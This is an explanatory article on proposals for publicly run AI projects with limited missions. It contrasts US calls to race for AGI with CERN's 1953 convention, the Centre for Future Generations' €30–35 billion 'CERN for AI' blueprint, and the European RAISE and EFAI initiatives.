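# Proposals for state AI projects with bounded, scientific or defensive missions

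## What a bounded state AI project is, and what it is an alternative to

A bounded state AI project is a publicly run or backed effort to develop artificial intelligence (AI) whose founders limit its task in advance. They may confine it to scientific research, to defence against attacks that AI makes easier, or to systems that lack the most dangerous abilities. Examples and proposals include a European laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, and a US government programme that applies AI to science. Others are described as differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Supporters propose such projects as an alternative to a state project to build the world's most powerful AI before a rival does.

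### The technology at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI, in a paper on international security, describes them as systems that plan, reason and coordinate across broad cognitive work, unlike narrow applications such as image recognition. A government that commits to staying at the frontier takes on a task that changes whenever its competitors build more capable systems.

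Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. They also report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few say it already exists. This disagreement matters for any government that makes AGI its goal, because officials who disagree about whether AGI exists will have trouble agreeing on whether they have achieved it.

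Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. They measure it in chips, hours of chip time or total arithmetic operations (FLOP). In *Noteworthy* (2025), a Center for a New American Security publication, Vivek Chilukuri ranks access to compute among the biggest barriers to entry in AI. A government can buy compute, lend it to researchers or cap it.

A dual-use technology serves both protective or civilian purposes and harmful or military ones. AI is an acute case because one general ability can serve both. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that existing systems could already advance drug discovery and reinvent dangerous chemicals.

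### Three American calls to win a race

An open-ended mandate is an instruction to win, lead or reach the most capable AI first, with no defined end. Three American texts from 2024 and 2025 call for such a mandate or assume one.

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national effort. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024 with "Situational Awareness", an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that April. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, which gave him a commercial interest in the subject.

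In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to outright nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He calls his main claim descriptive, but in the companion chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that "the United States must win", because superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on all rivals. He expects companies to turn to civilian uses once the initial danger has passed and the world has stabilised, but he does not say how to determine when that has happened or who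 would decide. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, objected that the essay's case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

The idea gained official backing five months later, in November 2024, when all 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the USCC in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead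 of others.

This task has no clear end, although "acquiring" something normally does. The Commission defines AGI as systems as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains, but then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher and close to superintelligence. The stated purpose of the contracts is also "U.S. AGI leadership", which a country holds only as long as nobody overtakes it.

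The third text is *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with President Trump's statement that national security requires the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan relies on private companies to lead and does not propose a Manhattan Project. The federal government is to help them through lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of controls on chip exports. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, finds that it conspicuously omits AGI and superintelligence, although Trump promised on the day of its release to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". The plan gives an open-ended mandate to the whole government and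 American industry, with no single laboratory in charge.

The Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, an awkward precedent because the space race had a goal that anyone could check. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the decade was out, and NASA met it in 1969. The Action Plan aims for the most powerful AI systems and the largest "AI ecosystem", but both measures depend on what other countries have. In comments by Brookie, Herr and colleagues published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Trey Herr asks what the race is toward and warns that without an answer it will be hard to say when the United States has won. Two other contributors, Ananya Kumar and Nitansha Bansal, observe that the competing governments have "no common scoreboard". Herr recalls the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before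 the First World War, in which new designs kept costing more than their builders had expected, but a country that stopped would have handed technical leadership to the other.

The Commission's later work supports them. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes the Commission's next annual report as calling for a sweeping initiative to stay ahead in quantum technologies and AI. The USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), written by the Commission's research staff, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on a different contest. It argues that China's open AI models take less compute to deploy, and that Chinese factories using them generate industrial data no rival has. Even successful controls on training compute might therefore fail to stop China from gaining an advantage. If this is right, a country could reach AGI first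 and still be behind in another important area.

Despite this, US politicians still describe AI development as a race. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a congressional hearing in June 2026, members of both parties backed keeping the American lead. Rendall and colleagues, who think the race is dangerous, quote a September 2026 statement by Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

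### Four kinds of limit

A bounded mission is a project mandate that fixes in advance what the project must deliver, what it may not build, or what its results may be used for. Founders can also cap a project's scale or duration, but such a cap works best in support of another limit because it does not restrict the project's purpose. A small project ordered to win an AI race would still be racing, even if its size made it less likely to win.

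The AI Safety Project, one of the institutions that Ho and colleagues sketched, is limited by what it would deliver, which is technical ways to reduce the risks of AI. It would gather leading researchers and engineers and give them compute and access to advanced models. The paper compares it to CERN and to ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. The comparison with ITER is a little generous, because ITER's partners will know when they have built their reactor, while safety research has no clear point of completion. A limit on the deliverable may therefore define what a project works on without defining when it ends.

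A charter can limit the abilities of the AI systems themselves. One charter might allow a public laboratory to train models of protein structures and new materials but forbid it to train any general-purpose system. The laboratory would then build what Rendall and colleagues call narrow AI, whose functions stay within specific domains. Another charter might allow systems with broad knowledge but forbid them to act. That would confine the laboratory to non-agentic AI, which answers, predicts or explains without pursuing goals through its own actions. Inspectors would need a test for either rule. OpenAI describes the boundary between specialised and general capabilities as increasingly blurred, because general systems are taking over specialised functions. A laboratory limited to narrow AI might therefore be unable to build the best protein model.

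The Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner cites as a model for AI, limited how a weapon could be used. Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The agreement did not limit the bomb's power. Limits on use leave the dangerous ability in existence and depend on the good faith of whoever holds it, or on someone able to check. They may still be the only limits available for dual-use technology, because banning the ability would also remove its civilian benefits.

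Scale is the bluntest of the four. Aschenbrenner mentions proposals for a public computing cloud for academics with "a few hundred million in compute", and dismisses them as a category error. He forecasts that developers will train leading models in 2027 or 2028 on clusters that cost more than $100 billion, hundreds of times as much. A project on the academic budget could not reach the frontier even if its staff wanted to. Supporters of bounded projects may see that as an advantage, but the protection weakens over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, after four years a fixed budget would buy a model that would have cost a hundred times as much at the start. A spending cap therefore keeps a project behind the frontier without holding it below any particular level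 of danger.

### Bounded in one respect, open-ended in another

Most real proposals mix the two. The government project in *Situational Awareness* has an almost entirely open-ended aim, yet Aschenbrenner wants limits on what the winner may do. The United States would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a commitment not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dual-use applications. A reader who saw only the commitment on offensive use might mistake this for a bounded mission.

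The Frontier AI Collaborative, another institution that Ho and colleagues describe, has the reverse mixture. It would be an international partnership of governments and companies that spreads access to advanced AI, above all to societies that the market serves badly. This purpose is specific and benign, but the Collaborative would have to obtain or build cutting-edge systems, so its technical task would grow with every advance elsewhere. Ho and colleagues warn that the dual-use nature of general-purpose AI might make it hard to distribute those systems widely.

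The academic computing cloud is a different kind of project, with a modest cost and, in the basic proposal, no rule about what its users may train. Bounded work can also be part of a race. The White House's Action Plan calls for scientific datasets, research on how AI systems work internally, and investment in biosecurity, the prevention of biological attacks and accidents. Each could be a limited programme with its own purpose, but the plan's declared aim is global dominance, so the limits last only while officials see them as compatible with that aim.

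### Five questions to ask of any project

Labels such as "scientific", "defensive" or "safe" therefore determine very little about a project. Five questions help identify what its founders have actually committed to, and they apply to race programmes as well as bounded ones.

1. What must the project deliver, and when is it finished? A usable answer describes something that an outsider could inspect. "A working reactor" qualifies and "leadership" does not.

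2. What may it not build or do? The Commission's recommendation of 2024 places no restriction on the AGI that its programme would acquire. For a bounded project the answer should cover both the systems and their uses, since a rule about one leaves the other free.

3. Who can widen the mission? Limits that a minister can lift by letter are weaker than limits that need a vote of parliament or the consent of several states. The Commission would have Congress hand broad contracting authority to the executive branch, and with it, in effect, much of the power to decide what the project becomes. Aschenbrenner, who notes that Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project, suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of a new one.

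4. What money and compute does it have? A project may have an admirable charter and too few chips to carry it out. It may also have so many that a change of orders would turn it into a frontier laboratory within months. The Commission's recommendation names no sum, while Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions.

5. What is it meant to do if a rival pulls ahead? A race programme has a ready answer, which is to go faster. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the United States could spend some of it on safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. With a lead of only two months he expects the country to race on regardless. A bounded project could carry on with its task, ask for a wider mandate, or pass its results and its chips to someone who is racing. Founders who leave the point open are leaving it to whichever politicians are in office when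 the alarm comes.

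## The blueprint for a European CERN for AI

Europeans who want a public AI laboratory usually point to CERN. Twelve states signed its founding convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, according to CERN's *Where did it all begin?*, and the treaty came into force in September 1954. The convention is short and sets tight limits, at least some of which are dropped in most of the AI proposals that use CERN's name.

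### What the 1953 convention permits

The original text of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (UK Foreign Office, 1960) confines CERN to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The text directs CERN to build and run two particle accelerators: a proton synchrotron of more than 10 billion electronvolts and a synchro-cyclotron of about 600 million electronvolts. It also allows CERN to study cosmic rays, work on theory and organise exchanges of scientists. Anything further requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states.

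A new country could join CERN only if every existing member agreed. Each member had one vote in the governing Council, whatever it paid. Contributions followed national income, and no state had to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme. In the first years France and Britain each paid 23.84%, and Greece paid less than 1%. The convention left the total budget to the Council. Members could not give notice to leave until the convention had been in force for seven years, which gave the accelerator builders a period of secure funding. The director and staff could not take instructions from any government. Members could withhold their own secrets for reasons of national security, but not CERN's results.

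Amendments to CERN's *Convention* that took effect in 1971 kept the two original machines in the programme, but allowed "one or more" laboratories instead of one. They also added an accelerator of about 300 billion electronvolts, 30 times the threshold set for the larger machine in 1953. The ban on military work and the duty to publish did not change. CERN is therefore bounded in its subject and in the use of its results, but hardly at all in scale. Its physicists have pursued higher energies for seven decades with no fixed end point. This has alarmed few governments, because building a more powerful accelerator does not give anyone a more powerful weapon.

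Particle physics suited a single shared machine. The machine cost more than any one nation could afford, according to CERN Courier's *Edoardo Amaldi and the birth of Big Science*, and the members gave up little by sharing it. A Norwegian and an Italian could study the same collisions, and neither country lost anything if the other's physicist made the discovery. The encyclopaedia entry *Cern (European Laboratory for Particle Physics)* describes the field as one where cooperation could easily prevail over competition. No company was building a rival accelerator and hiring away the staff.

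That harmlessness was partly the founders' choice. In the late 1940s, according to Physics Today's *I. I. Rabi and the birth of CERN*, high-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research, and the word "physics" still suggested reactors, bombs and state secrets. French officials and scientists were promoting a laboratory with a research reactor, which would have had to exclude West Germany. According to Krige's *CERN's early history revisited*, the American physicist I. I. Rabi wanted to make clear that Washington would not look favourably on a reactor. A laboratory with only accelerators could admit West Germany, a recent enemy, and leaving out the equipment with the most obvious military uses also made it much easier to publish everything.

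### One phrase, several institutions

The phrase "CERN for AI" was first used in complaints that university laboratories were too small. Hill's *Why we need a CERN for AI* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argued that automated machine reading alone would take any one university group a lifetime, and that corporate laboratories concentrated on advertising and monitoring content. It also quotes Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who said that most AI research happened in isolation.

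*A European Vision for AI*, by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, was the founding call for CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. When the European Commission proposed a "lighthouse centre" for AI research in 2020, Hoos welcomed it as a step towards an AI equivalent of CERN, though Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* reported that researchers were divided. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated computing infrastructure, together with research and "pre-competitive" development, the stage before companies turn results into products. At its simplest, this is a publicly funded computing service for academics, who choose their own research questions. By 2023 Hoos and Irgens wanted a more directed effort. They blamed Europe's weakness on a lack of scale and focus, and recommended running large, coordinated projects as CERN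 does.

Chatham House, the London think tank, discusses a "CERN for AI" as a safety laboratory that would coordinate research across borders, noting that several countries had created AI safety institutes but that no single global institution did this work. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a civilian project in which countries and companies pool their resources to build advanced AI, though he finds the phrase clunky. The Future of Life Institute (2024) applies the phrase to a single facility for all frontier training runs, which would need a legal monopoly.

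A politician who endorses "a CERN for AI" could mean funding a computing service, a safety laboratory or a frontier developer, and these would need very different limits. A budget can limit a computing service, and a list of deliverables can keep a safety laboratory to its subject. Neither would limit a frontier developer, because its task grows as its competitors' systems improve.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the idea on 18 July 2024 but left the choice open. She proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool the continent's resources, as CERN does. The Commission later compared its RAISE programme to CERN, but Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* says RAISE is not a CERN at all.

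### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The most detailed proposal comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. It published its first report, *CERN for AI*, on 4 September 2024, less than seven weeks after von der Leyen's announcement (Centre for Future Generations, 2024). The report, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, works out the project's scale and cost. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written by a team with most of the same members, sets out the institution's research structure, governance, membership and law. Reddel and Pataki, who both worked on the CFG reports, object in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier versions of the idea focused narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia.

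CFG's laboratory would "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up socially useful applications. CFG uses "trustworthy" to mean, roughly, that a system is safe, reliable and secure, and that someone is accountable for it. CFG chose general-purpose AI because it increasingly matches specialised models. The laboratory could still build specialised models where the benefits were exceptional, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins.

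The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes in parallel. Juijn and colleagues argue that private developers mostly copy one another, so if their shared approach cannot produce trustworthy AI, they will all fail. They say a public laboratory should therefore back neglected approaches that are less likely to fail together. One candidate combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Another aims at systems that can be mathematically proven to stay within specified constraints. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to this line of work. A third would imitate human reasoning to make behaviour more predictable. The fourth is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify what the internal patterns of a neural network do.

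Petropoulos and colleagues divide the work into foundational research, scaling, applications and hardware. They would reserve at least 25% of spending on compute and staff for foundational research, because they fear the money would otherwise go to projects that promise quick results. The rule is useful because an auditor could check it, but it allows up to three-quarters of that spending to go elsewhere, including to large foundation models.

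The management model comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which funded the forerunner of the internet. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended ARPA-style agencies in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Under CFG's plan, a programme director would first spend three months refining a proposal with a panel of independent experts. The proposal would need a strategy, measures of success and checkpoints. If it passed, the director would have five to seven years to run the programme, with wide freedom to award grants, set challenges and choose partners. This time limit would apply to each programme but not to the institution itself. CFG would accept a failure rate of around 90% if the successes were large enough. Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe, while in-house teams at a secure site would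 handle sensitive research.

### The chips and the money

Juijn and colleagues estimate that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, to compete with leading companies by 2026. It would house them on no more than five campuses. The estimate of €30–35 billion over three years is based on the following figures.

| Item | € billion | Main assumption |
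|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 13 | 200,000 at about €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | 5 | Markups of 28% within racks and 15% between them |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | 4.5 | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | 1.5 | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour at 80% use |
| Other operations | 1 | Maintenance and governance |
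| Total | 31.5 | |

The energy assumptions actually come to about €0.9 billion, but the error hardly affects the total because chips, connections and buildings make up nearly four-fifths of it. The average of €500,000 a year for staff reflects the laboratory's need to compete with companies that offer top researchers millions in shares. CERN, by contrast, recruits largely from universities.

For Europe this would be a very large purchase. The EU's shared supercomputers held about 32,000 AI chips at the time, mostly older types, and EU rules limited a single "AI factory", a computing centre for start-ups and researchers, to about 5,000 superchips. CERN costs about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, shared among 24 member states, according to a CERN brochure. An opinion article by the Centre for Future Generations puts the cost of a CERN for AI at a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year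 research fund. Juijn and colleagues call it unrealistic to raise that much just by moving money within the EU budget. They consider both joint borrowing and a pool of money from the Commission, member states and companies.

The sum was much less impressive by industry standards. Google had ordered 400,000 of the same superchips, and Microsoft was spending $19 billion on data centres every quarter. A week before the second report appeared, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to invest $100 billion in American data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues replied that money mattered less than it had. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just built a strong model with relatively few resources, and progress was coming increasingly from new training methods, which gave newcomers a chance to compete. That may justify funding a range of unusual research, but it also weakens the case for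 buying 200,000 superchips at once.

The portfolio also limits how many chips each programme can use. An equal split among three to ten programmes would give each between 20,000 and 67,000, whereas OpenAI and xAI expected to have campuses with 100,000 in 2025. The laboratory could concentrate its chips on one big training run, but the other programmes would then have to wait. Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that parallel bets need more compute than a single one. They also expected companies to build much larger sites after 2025, so their target reflected the competition only at that time. The chips last about four years on average, after which the members would have to buy replacements.

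### Members, boards and legal basis

The founding members would be countries of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work, such as foundational research that is safe to share. Petropoulos and colleagues also want rules for suspending or expelling a country that, for example, passes on technology without permission.

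Political representatives of the member states would sit on the governing board. This is meant to keep political control in the open, rather than have governments influence a nominally neutral board from behind the scenes. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions on scaling up and distributing models, but stay out of daily management.

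Two boards of independent experts would advise the laboratory. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether it was keeping to its purpose, publish parts of its findings, and draft a plan for strengthening oversight as AI grew more capable. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which programmes to expand and which models to release, and would audit safety and security. Both would report to the politicians but could not overrule them. Their influence would depend largely on publicity, since a government that ignored a published audit would at least have to explain why.

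To help choose a legal basis, CFG commissioned The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, to compare six institutions. The comparison favoured a joint undertaking, a legal form under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union that the EU uses for research partnerships with industry. A joint undertaking can take private money, pay competitive salaries, sell products and admit countries outside the EU. It is also quick to set up. CERN's founders needed more than two and a half years to get from a provisional agreement in February 1952 to a treaty in force. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. However, EuroHPC has had trouble hiring and had only 36 staff after one recruitment drive, while CFG's laboratory would need 3,000.

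The faster route, a joint undertaking, protects the mission less than a convention like CERN's, which can be amended only if every member state accepts the change in writing. The Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, creates a joint undertaking by regulation and can amend that regulation by qualified majority. It used this procedure in 2024 to add AI factories to EuroHPC's tasks. That change was sensible enough, but the same procedure could give a laboratory for trustworthy AI a different mission.

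### Where the analogy fails

CERN's rules were workable because its results had little immediate commercial or military value. Unlike a published particle measurement, a general-purpose AI model has both kinds of value and is a tool that anyone with a copy can run without the original laboratory.

CERN's founding treaty required it to make everything available, but CFG's blueprint would abandon that duty in stages. The laboratory would first release its models openly. Once models became too dangerous for that, it would license them to vetted firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them. Security would tighten as the models became more dangerous. Juijn and colleagues want the sensitive part of the laboratory to withstand criminal gangs and most standard operations by leading state hackers, and they recommend occasional integrity tests for employees.

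Neutrality would also be harder for CFG's laboratory to maintain than it was for CERN. CERN's first members included West Germany, eight years after the war, and communist Yugoslavia. It could admit them because the laboratory held little worth stealing. CFG's laboratory would have to judge which governments to trust with its models, and it could bar companies with ties to untrusted states. Weighted voting would also give the countries that pay the most a stronger claim on the results.

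The laboratory would not keep CERN's ban on military work either. CFG wants the laboratory to strengthen European security and gives automated cybersecurity and intelligence gathering as examples of sensitive programmes. It describes these as defensive but also warns that advances in AI cybersecurity could help attackers. Rabi's generation dealt with a similar danger by leaving the reactor out of CERN. The nearest equivalent in an AI laboratory is the powerful general-purpose model, which CFG puts at the centre of the project.

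The remaining parts of the analogy are pooled money, shared infrastructure and public control. These are real attractions, but they would be just as useful to a project with no limits.

### Can a laboratory that must match the frontier be bounded?

CFG answers that Europe's laboratory should look for new methods that make AI trustworthy and, in Juijn and colleagues' phrase, "topple the game board". It should not try to beat American companies at their current methods, because the companies have more experience, more confidential knowledge and better infrastructure. The laboratory's success would push private developers to raise their own standards.

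Petropoulos and colleagues nevertheless make it a basic requirement that the institution be able to "one day responsibly push the envelope" of the world's most advanced AI systems, even if it does not do so from the start. It must also improve Europe's competitiveness and security from day one. The earlier report justifies the chips partly by arguing that any successful method will need to be scaled up to the level of competitive models. So the mission restricts how the laboratory should advance AI and who should control it, but not how capable its systems can become.

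A European project has good reasons to want to be near the frontier. Researchers who work only with weak models may miss failures that appear in strong ones. If most customers choose the best product, a trustworthy but inferior model might attract few users and not change anyone's standards. Europe could also lose access to foreign systems, and the blueprint notes that Apple and Meta had already withheld some AI products from the EU. A safety laboratory of the kind Ho and colleagues describe could avoid part of this difficulty by studying other developers' models, but only while those developers gave it access.

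The choice depends on whether safety research needs its own frontier models or only dependable access to them. If access is enough, Europe could have a bounded laboratory for far less than €30 billion. Otherwise, the laboratory has to keep up with its competitors, and its limits must come from rules about what it may train and release. The blueprint has rules for release but sets no level of capability at which training must stop.

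Juijn and colleagues also describe how the laboratory's mission would expand if AI became more dangerous. While private companies publish strong open models, the laboratory can build on those instead of duplicating them. If new models could help someone make biological weapons, the authors think open release should be restricted. The laboratory would then have to take on its most ambitious work, developing the next generation of closed models itself.

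### The five questions

1. What must it deliver, and when is it finished? Individual programmes would have checkpoints and end after five to seven years. The institution as a whole would pursue trustworthy general-purpose AI, for which the authors offer no final test. CERN's founders at least named two machines that an inspector could go and see.

2. What may it not build or do? Very little is ruled out in advance. More capable models would trigger stricter security and narrower distribution, and the design contains no ban on military work like CERN's.

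3. Who can widen the mission? The member governments can. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that major strategic changes might need a supermajority of the founding members as well as of the full membership, which would be a substantial safeguard if the regulation included it. The expert boards could only object.

4. What money and compute does it have? The design calls for €30–35 billion over three years and 200,000 superchips. That would be enough to turn the laboratory into a frontier developer for a while. It would stay one only if its members kept paying for new chips.

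5. What is it meant to do if a rival pulls ahead? There is no standing instruction, but the authors' response to Stargate is a fair guide. They told the EU to treat the American announcement as encouragement to strengthen its own industry, and warned that catching up would cost more the longer Europe waited.

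## RAISE and EFAI: what European governments set up

European governments set up two much smaller projects instead of the €30 billion laboratory. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, began in November 2025 as a virtual institute, a network with no campus of its own, on a pilot budget of €107 million. On 2 December 2026, seven states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is to have a research laboratory. RAISE stays small because it has little money and serves mainly scientists. EFAI has more money and freedom, and its founders announced it at a summit where the French president spoke of winning the AI race.

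### What RAISE pays for

RAISE came out of the Commission's AI in Science Strategy of October 2025. The strategy's two strands are the use of AI by researchers in other fields ("AI in science") and fundamental research into making AI safer, more robust and more trustworthy ("Science for AI"). The Commission earmarked €58 million of pilot money for doctoral training and for "Thematic Networks of Excellence", which are meant to link research groups across borders and help them turn their best results into products.

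Computing time comes from other budgets. The Commission planned to spend €600 million from Horizon Europe on computing for science, including time at AI "gigafactories". These very large computing centres do not exist yet, and the call for companies to build and run them opened only on 30 July 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC and several states will jointly buy time from the winners. Agence Europe reports that one class of gigafactory must reach at least 100,000 processors in its second phase.

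RAISE would control very little of this. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the CERN for AI blueprint, calculated in its press release *The RAISE trilemma* that member states and businesses would allocate more than 83% of gigafactory computing. At a centre with 100,000 processors, that would leave the EU at most 17,000, and RAISE's scientists would have to share those with other users.

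At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission also opened a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge support to RAISE. Seven organisations signed up at the start: the Novo Nordisk Foundation, Nvidia, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers, Mistral and Google DeepMind. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), their contributions are in kind and can be access to advanced models, computing capacity, software licences, data or training. Each organisation must show sustained support for AI in science beyond its direct commercial interests.

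That condition will be hard to enforce. Nvidia sells the chips that researchers would learn to use, and Google DeepMind and Mistral sell models. A young scientist who gets a free licence today may have to pay for one when she runs her own laboratory. The gifts could still be useful, particularly to universities that cannot afford the best models, but a public institute that relies on them has less control over which tools its researchers use.

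### The trilemma

Max Reddel, CFG's director for advanced AI, objected that the Commission was "trying to do too many things at once" with RAISE. CFG asked the Commission to choose between three institutions.

RAISE could give university researchers computing time. They need it because they have far fewer chips than companies, and the gap is growing. But Europe has only about 6% of the world's AI companies, so CFG expected much of the benefit to stay theoretical or go to other countries, where more firms could turn published results into products.

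It could fund risky inventions in the style of ARPA. CFG's model for this is SPRIN-D, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation. RAISE instead has a secretariat that coordinates Horizon Europe grants, and CFG expected RAISE to be too slow and too dependent on consensus to fund such inventions.

Or it could become a frontier laboratory for trustworthy AI. It would then need its own staff, because a large training run needs people who can find and fix faults together within hours, which a network of universities cannot easily do. It would also need much more money, and sooner than the EU's next long-term budget could supply it.

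The argument is strongest on money, because if the Commission divided €107 million between all three, it would have too little for even one. The argument is weaker as a matter of principle, since CFG's own blueprint combined the three. CFG was also comparing RAISE with its own design.

CFG did not discuss how well each option could be bounded. The frontier laboratory would be the hardest of the three to bound. In its press release, CFG asked for a clear decision without naming a favourite, but its earlier work leaves little doubt that it preferred the laboratory.

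### A diluted CERN

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, long-standing advocates of a CERN for AI, accused the Commission of diluting the model. Their criticism is justified. Unlike CERN, RAISE has no site or machines of its own, and its whole pilot budget is less than a tenth of what CERN spends in a year.

Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen presented the strategy as a step towards a CERN for AI. The Commission chose a distributed network because it considers European AI fragmented as well as short of money and computing power. Linking existing groups lets it pool what member states already fund without first deciding which country gets the laboratory. The phasing follows the EU's budget calendar. The current long-term budget ends in December 2027, and under the strategy larger sums would come from the next one and possibly from joint borrowing.

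A network is a sensible choice for using AI in science. A chemist who wants to train a model on her measurements needs her instruments and colleagues nearby, but she can use a distant computer over the internet. A single campus would be more useful to a team training a very large general-purpose model. The criticism that a network dilutes the effort is therefore fair if the goal was a frontier laboratory, but much less fair if the goal was to help Europe's scientists use AI.

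The distributed design would also make it difficult for one or two alarmed governments to change RAISE's purpose suddenly. CFG expected RAISE's main decisions to need the support of at least 14 of the EU's 27 member states, which is one of the features it blamed for slowness.

### EFAI: seven states and a laboratory

The founders of EFAI avoided the need for 14 states by starting with seven: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The French president's office, the Élysée, describes EFAI in its communiqué *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) as an open, non-profit research laboratory. It is meant to take on work that is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs too much computing and engineering for a university. The founders also want it to keep AI researchers in Europe and produce new technology start-ups.

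The communiqué's heading for the research programme is "Beyond Large Language Models". Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are trained mainly to predict text. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) says that the laboratory will study new architectures, such as models of the physical world that learn how objects move and respond, so that a robot, for example, can predict the effects of its actions. This claim needs confirmation, because AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and no person reads them before publication. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* instead describes the project as a joint laboratory for frontier AI models, intended to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

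The two descriptions imply different projects. A laboratory that looks for new architectures can do useful work with small models for years and report a failed idea as a finding, while one that builds frontier models has to match its competitors. The communiqué is closer to the first description, but it also promises breakthroughs. A promising new architecture would eventually need a large and expensive test, and CFG used the same reasoning to justify the chips in its blueprint.

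The communiqué promises "more than 1bn EUR" to start EFAI and welcomes an initial €800 million over five years from private founding partners. These include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD. The communiqué does not make clear whether the €800 million is part of the first billion. If it is, private partners would supply up to four-fifths of that sum. Le Fil IA reports that the seven countries are pooling the whole billion, which does not match the official text. The Commission says it will speed up approval of matching funds.

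The states' contribution is mainly computing time. They are "planning to" provide 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that most developers use to train AI. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, the five years of computing would be worth €1 billion. That is more than the private partners have committed, though the public computing is still only planned.

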